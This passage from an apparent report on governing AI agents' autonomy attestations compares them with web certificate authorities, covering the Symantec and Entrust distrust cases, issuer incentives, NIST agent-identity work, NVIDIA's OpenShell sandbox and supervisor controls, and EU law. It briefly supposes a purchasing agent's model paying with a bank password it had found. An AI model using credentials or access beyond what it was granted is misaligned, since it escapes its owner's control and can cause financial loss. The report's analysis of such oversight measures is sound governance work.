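
Website owners had to replace certificates that were otherwise still valid, or visitors would see a warning. Mozilla postponed its last step because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still hadn't replaced theirs. Chrome made exceptions for intermediate certificates that Apple and Google operated themselves under Symantec's roots. Nineteen months passed between Google's first proposal and the final removal.

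### Entrust, from 2024

Entrust was much smaller, though banks and governments relied on it. Its main failure in 2024 involved more than 20,000 extended validation certificates that it had issued without a required link to its policy document. No key was stolen and nobody obtained a certificate for someone else's website, but the rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within five days. Entrust argued that the omission was harmless and that revocation would disrupt its customers, and it kept issuing certificates with the same fault after learning of it.

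Questions on the bug tracker revealed further incidents, and reviewers found that Entrust had promised in 2020 to stop revoking certificates late. Entrust apologised and published a plan to change its staffing and procedures. In June 2024 Google announced it would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, because a pattern of failures over several years had "eroded confidence in their competence, reliability, and integrity".

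This withdrawal was gentler than Symantec's because existing certificates worked until they expired, so owners could switch at their next renewal. Chrome continued to accept Entrust certificates that were publicly logged by November 11, 2024, and Mozilla set its cutoff at the end of that month. Entrust began reselling certificates signed by another CA, SSL.com, and sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in January 2025. Chrome set similar cutoffs for the CAs Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock in 2025, and for eMudhra's remaining root in 2026.

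This kind of limit depends on the logs. A removed CA could backdate a new certificate, as WoSign did to get around a different deadline, but it can't change the timestamp from an independent log. A seller that wanted to stop accepting an issuer's new attestations but keep honouring the old ones would need a similar record of when each was signed.

### The case against the browser makers' power

No voter or court had appointed the companies whose decisions ended two CA businesses. Google also runs a CA that competes with the ones Google removes from Chrome's list of trusted CAs. A CA that loses Chrome's trust usually has to leave the market, and it has no independent body to appeal to.

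Browser makers can reply that someone has to make this choice and that visitors can't. They publish their policies and reasons, and much of the evidence is on a public tracker where the CA can respond. Having four separate programs also gives some protection against an unfair decision, but that protection is weak when one browser dominates.

A 2024 revision of eIDAS, the European Union's regulation on electronic identification, limits browser makers' power over certificate authorities (CAs) by requiring browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which come from CAs under government supervision. Hundreds of scientists had objected that browsers would be unable to act against a misbehaving CA with a government's backing. The final text lets a browser maker take precautions after a security breach, but it must notify the authorities, who can ask it to stop.

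Critics also argue that large CAs get more lenient treatment. In 2020 Let's Encrypt discovered that a bug had weakened one of its checks on about 3 million certificates. It deliberately missed the deadline for revoking more than a million of them because revoking them would have broken the websites using them. Let's Encrypt stayed on browsers' lists of trusted CAs, but Entrust was removed after giving a similar reason for late revocations in 2024.

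Size is probably only part of the explanation. Let's Encrypt disclosed the bug quickly and fixed it within hours, and its certificates lasted only 90 days, whereas Entrust had repeated a failure it had promised to correct. Still, removing Let's Encrypt would have affected far more websites, and Symantec's long withdrawal shows how much a CA's size can delay a penalty. An attestation issuer that became equally dominant would be just as hard to remove.

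### Candidates for the same jobs

Most of these jobs have no holder in the case of agents.

| Job | On the web | For autonomy attestations |
|---|---|---|
| Write common rules for issuers | CA/Browser Forum | No equivalent |
| Examine the issuers | Outside auditors, every year | No equivalent |
| Publish their failures | Mozilla's bug tracker | No equivalent |
| Stop accepting an issuer | Four root programs | Each relying party for itself |

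Feng and colleagues suggested a government institute, a nonprofit or a company as the issuer. A government institute such as the UK's AISI doesn't need applicants' fees and can already test unreleased models. But it isn't a regulator, and it mainly tests the most capable models. Governments are still working out how to identify their own agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the US government had no unified system for this across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

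A nonprofit such as METR is more independent than a commercial tester. METR says it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it depends on those companies for access. It could assess a handful of widely used models in depth, but it could hardly assess every company's purchasing agent.

A commercial issuer could hire enough testers or automate the work. Certificate authorities already have secure facilities for signing keys, contracts with large companies and experience with audits. But they are used to quick automated checks, not to testing how an agent behaves.

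Any of these issuers would still need someone able to stop accepting its signature. Browser makers are effective in this role partly because their own customers rely on the certificates, so a careless CA makes their product less safe.

An agent platform can suspend an agent, but it earns money from the developers and owners whose agents it hosts. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini could cut off nearly every agent in the index by Staufer and colleagues, a concentration of power similar to the browser makers', but their customers are the agents' developers rather than the seller.

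Payment networks serve both buyers and sellers, and they already enforce rules on merchants. They require merchants to follow a common security standard for card data, and the bank of a merchant that doesn't comply can charge it penalties or stop processing its card payments. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes for recognising approved shopping agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, lets the network see whether a person was present for a purchase. That is close to what the seller in the example wants to know, and the network could compare it with later complaints. But a company that buys a €4 million machine will probably pay by bank transfer, where the card networks' rules don't apply.

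Cloud providers can block an agent running on their own machines. Okta, which sells login and access software, has formed the Blueprint Alliance with Amazon's cloud business AWS and the security company CrowdStrike. Anthony (2026) reports in *Okta builds shared architecture for agent runtime security* that they plan to combine information about agents' identities with controls on running agents across different vendors' products. Such an alliance could help a company control its own agents, but a seller would benefit only if the cloud provider also agreed to act on the seller's complaints about a paying customer.

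Large shopping platforms may be the closest match to browser makers, because they act for sellers. Amazon already blocks outside agents. A platform could instead admit agents with attestations from issuers it has approved, and remove an issuer whose agents caused too many disputes. The platform might also favour its own shopping agent, as critics suspect Google of favouring its own CA.

### Who pays the issuer?

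A website pays the certificate authority that issues its certificate, or sponsors do, as with Let's Encrypt. The visitor who relies on the certificate pays nothing and has no say in who issues it. With autonomy certificates, the developer would probably choose and pay the issuer in the same way. A strict issuer would then lose business to a lenient one unless someone penalised leniency.

Let *g* be what an issuer gains from testing carelessly, *p* the chance that someone proves it and *V* the value of the business it would lose. Careless testing pays if:

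*g* > *p* × *V*

If carelessness saves an issuer €200,000 and its business is worth €5 million, careful testing is more profitable only when carelessness carries more than a 4% chance of losing the business. A certificate authority (CA) can face a high chance of being caught because anyone can search the certificate logs, and it has a lot to lose because removal from Chrome ends its business. An autonomy issuer is less likely to be caught because a seller can't see whether a person approved a payment, and it loses less if relying parties don't act together.

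A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers changed the arrangement:

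1. Auditors were assigned at random, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid them a fixed fee.
3. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants themselves reduced their pollution. The experiment tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

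The first two could carry over to agents fairly easily. A shopping platform could collect fees from developers and assign the testers. Repeating the measurements is harder because an agent may have changed since its first test, whereas a second inspector can return to the same chimney. A regulator also backed the Gujarat scheme and could make the plants take part.

### NIST's work on agent identity

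The US standards agency NIST has begun official work on part of the problem. In the draft paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. They ask what information an agent's identity has to include, and whether that information should stay fixed or change with each task. They also ask how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to connect an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions.

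These questions cover much of what the seller dealing with the purchasing agent needs to know. But the first project will deal with agents inside an organisation, which has more control over them and can see what they do. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The buyer's company could use the resulting guidance to manage its purchasing agent, but the seller, to whom that agent is external, would have to wait for any later work.

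The February paper received more than 600 formal responses. By November, NIST was planning a demonstration project based on them, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The February paper describes the intended result as a practice guide with example systems built in NIST's laboratories from commercially available products. A practice guide can show companies what works, but they don't have to follow it.

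In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on the responses to argue, like the OpenID Foundation's group, that agents should have their own identifiers and credentials. It recommends building on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. Companies have a harder time with consumers' agents, because they have little or no control over such an agent's identity and may mistake it for its user. Work on credentials that would tie these agents to their users is still at an early stage.

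The post also warns against asking people to approve too much. Attackers sometimes send a victim repeated login requests until the victim accepts one, and NIST expects agents that ask constantly to teach their users the same habit of giving in. Users could instead approve a plan for the whole task in advance. The warning complicates the purchasing agent's rule, because if sellers reward agents whose attestations promise a separate approval for every payment, companies may collect more approvals from people who consider each one less carefully.

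NIST promised in August to set out principles for durable agent identity and authorization, and on October 27 it published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Like the first, it is advice to designers and creates no body that could examine or remove issuers.

### What DigiCert and Nvidia launched

Companies are already selling products for controlling agents. In September 2026 DigiCert, the CA that took over Symantec's certificate business, made its AI Trust Manager generally available. The company says organisations can use it to discover, manage and verify their AI agents, according to *DigiCert AI trust manager enhances security*. In the announcement, DigiCert promises "verifiable identity" and control over agents' authority. An organisation can verify who an agent is and what its owner permits without testing whether the agent stops for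 approval.

On September 28, NVIDIA (2026) launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, a reference design for enforcing limits on agents in both software and hardware. The hardware monitoring is optional, as Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, points out. The software part, OpenShell, runs each agent in a sandbox and denies access unless the operator has granted it. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the controls work as follows:

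- The sandbox restricts which files and networks the agent can reach, and the restrictions stay in place if the agent writes and runs new code or starts other programs.
- A supervisor outside the sandbox checks each outgoing request. It can let the agent read from a service and block it from changing anything there.
- The supervisor keeps the real passwords and keys. It adds them to a request only after the request has passed the checks.
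- A "policy prover" uses formal logic to check whether the permissions in a policy stay within the operator's limits. If they don't, it gives an example of an action that would exceed them.

If these claims hold, the purchasing agent's model could not pay with a bank password it had found, because it would never have the real one. The prover could also give an issuer better evidence than trial purchases would for some claims, such as that the agent has no permission to contact the bank directly. Its result covers only the permissions the policy describes.

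The buyer's company installs and configures OpenShell, so OpenShell makes an agent keep to its owner's rules, not a seller's. The owner can loosen the policy at any time, so a seller would need an attestation of the policy currently in force, from a signer it had some reason to trust.

### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

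These powers apply to the company that provides the model. A different company usually builds the purchasing agent on top of it, and neither the Act nor US federal law requires that agent to carry an attestation of its autonomy level.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must draw up a signed or machine-readable declaration that the system conforms to the rules. In some cases an independent body must examine the system and issue a certificate, which it can later suspend or withdraw, much like an autonomy certificate with a working revocation procedure. However, the high-risk list covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and would not normally include an agent that orders machine parts. The provider also keeps the declaration for the authorities, not for other agents to read.

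An attestation could still have legal effect without a law written for it. Under eIDAS, a European court can't reject an attestation merely because it is electronic. The regulation covers attestations about the characteristics or permissions of a person, an organisation or an object, though it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as an object. If a government-supervised "qualified" issuer causes a loss, the law presumes it was negligent unless it can prove otherwise. That would give issuers a strong reason to test agents carefully, but it might also discourage them from vouching for anything as uncertain as an agent's behaviour.

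Laws against deception also apply to issuers. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe, which issued privacy seals to websites, had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it promised to make, going back to 2006. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. A root program can penalize a CA faster and more severely than this.

The attestation may matter most in a dispute between buyer and seller. Nearly every US state has adopted a law under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. California also bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. A buyer whose purchasing agent placed an unwanted order would therefore start with a weak case. But suppose the seller, to protect itself, had read and accepted an attestation that a person approves every payment. The buyer could then argue that the seller knew the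 agent's limits and should have asked for proof of approval.
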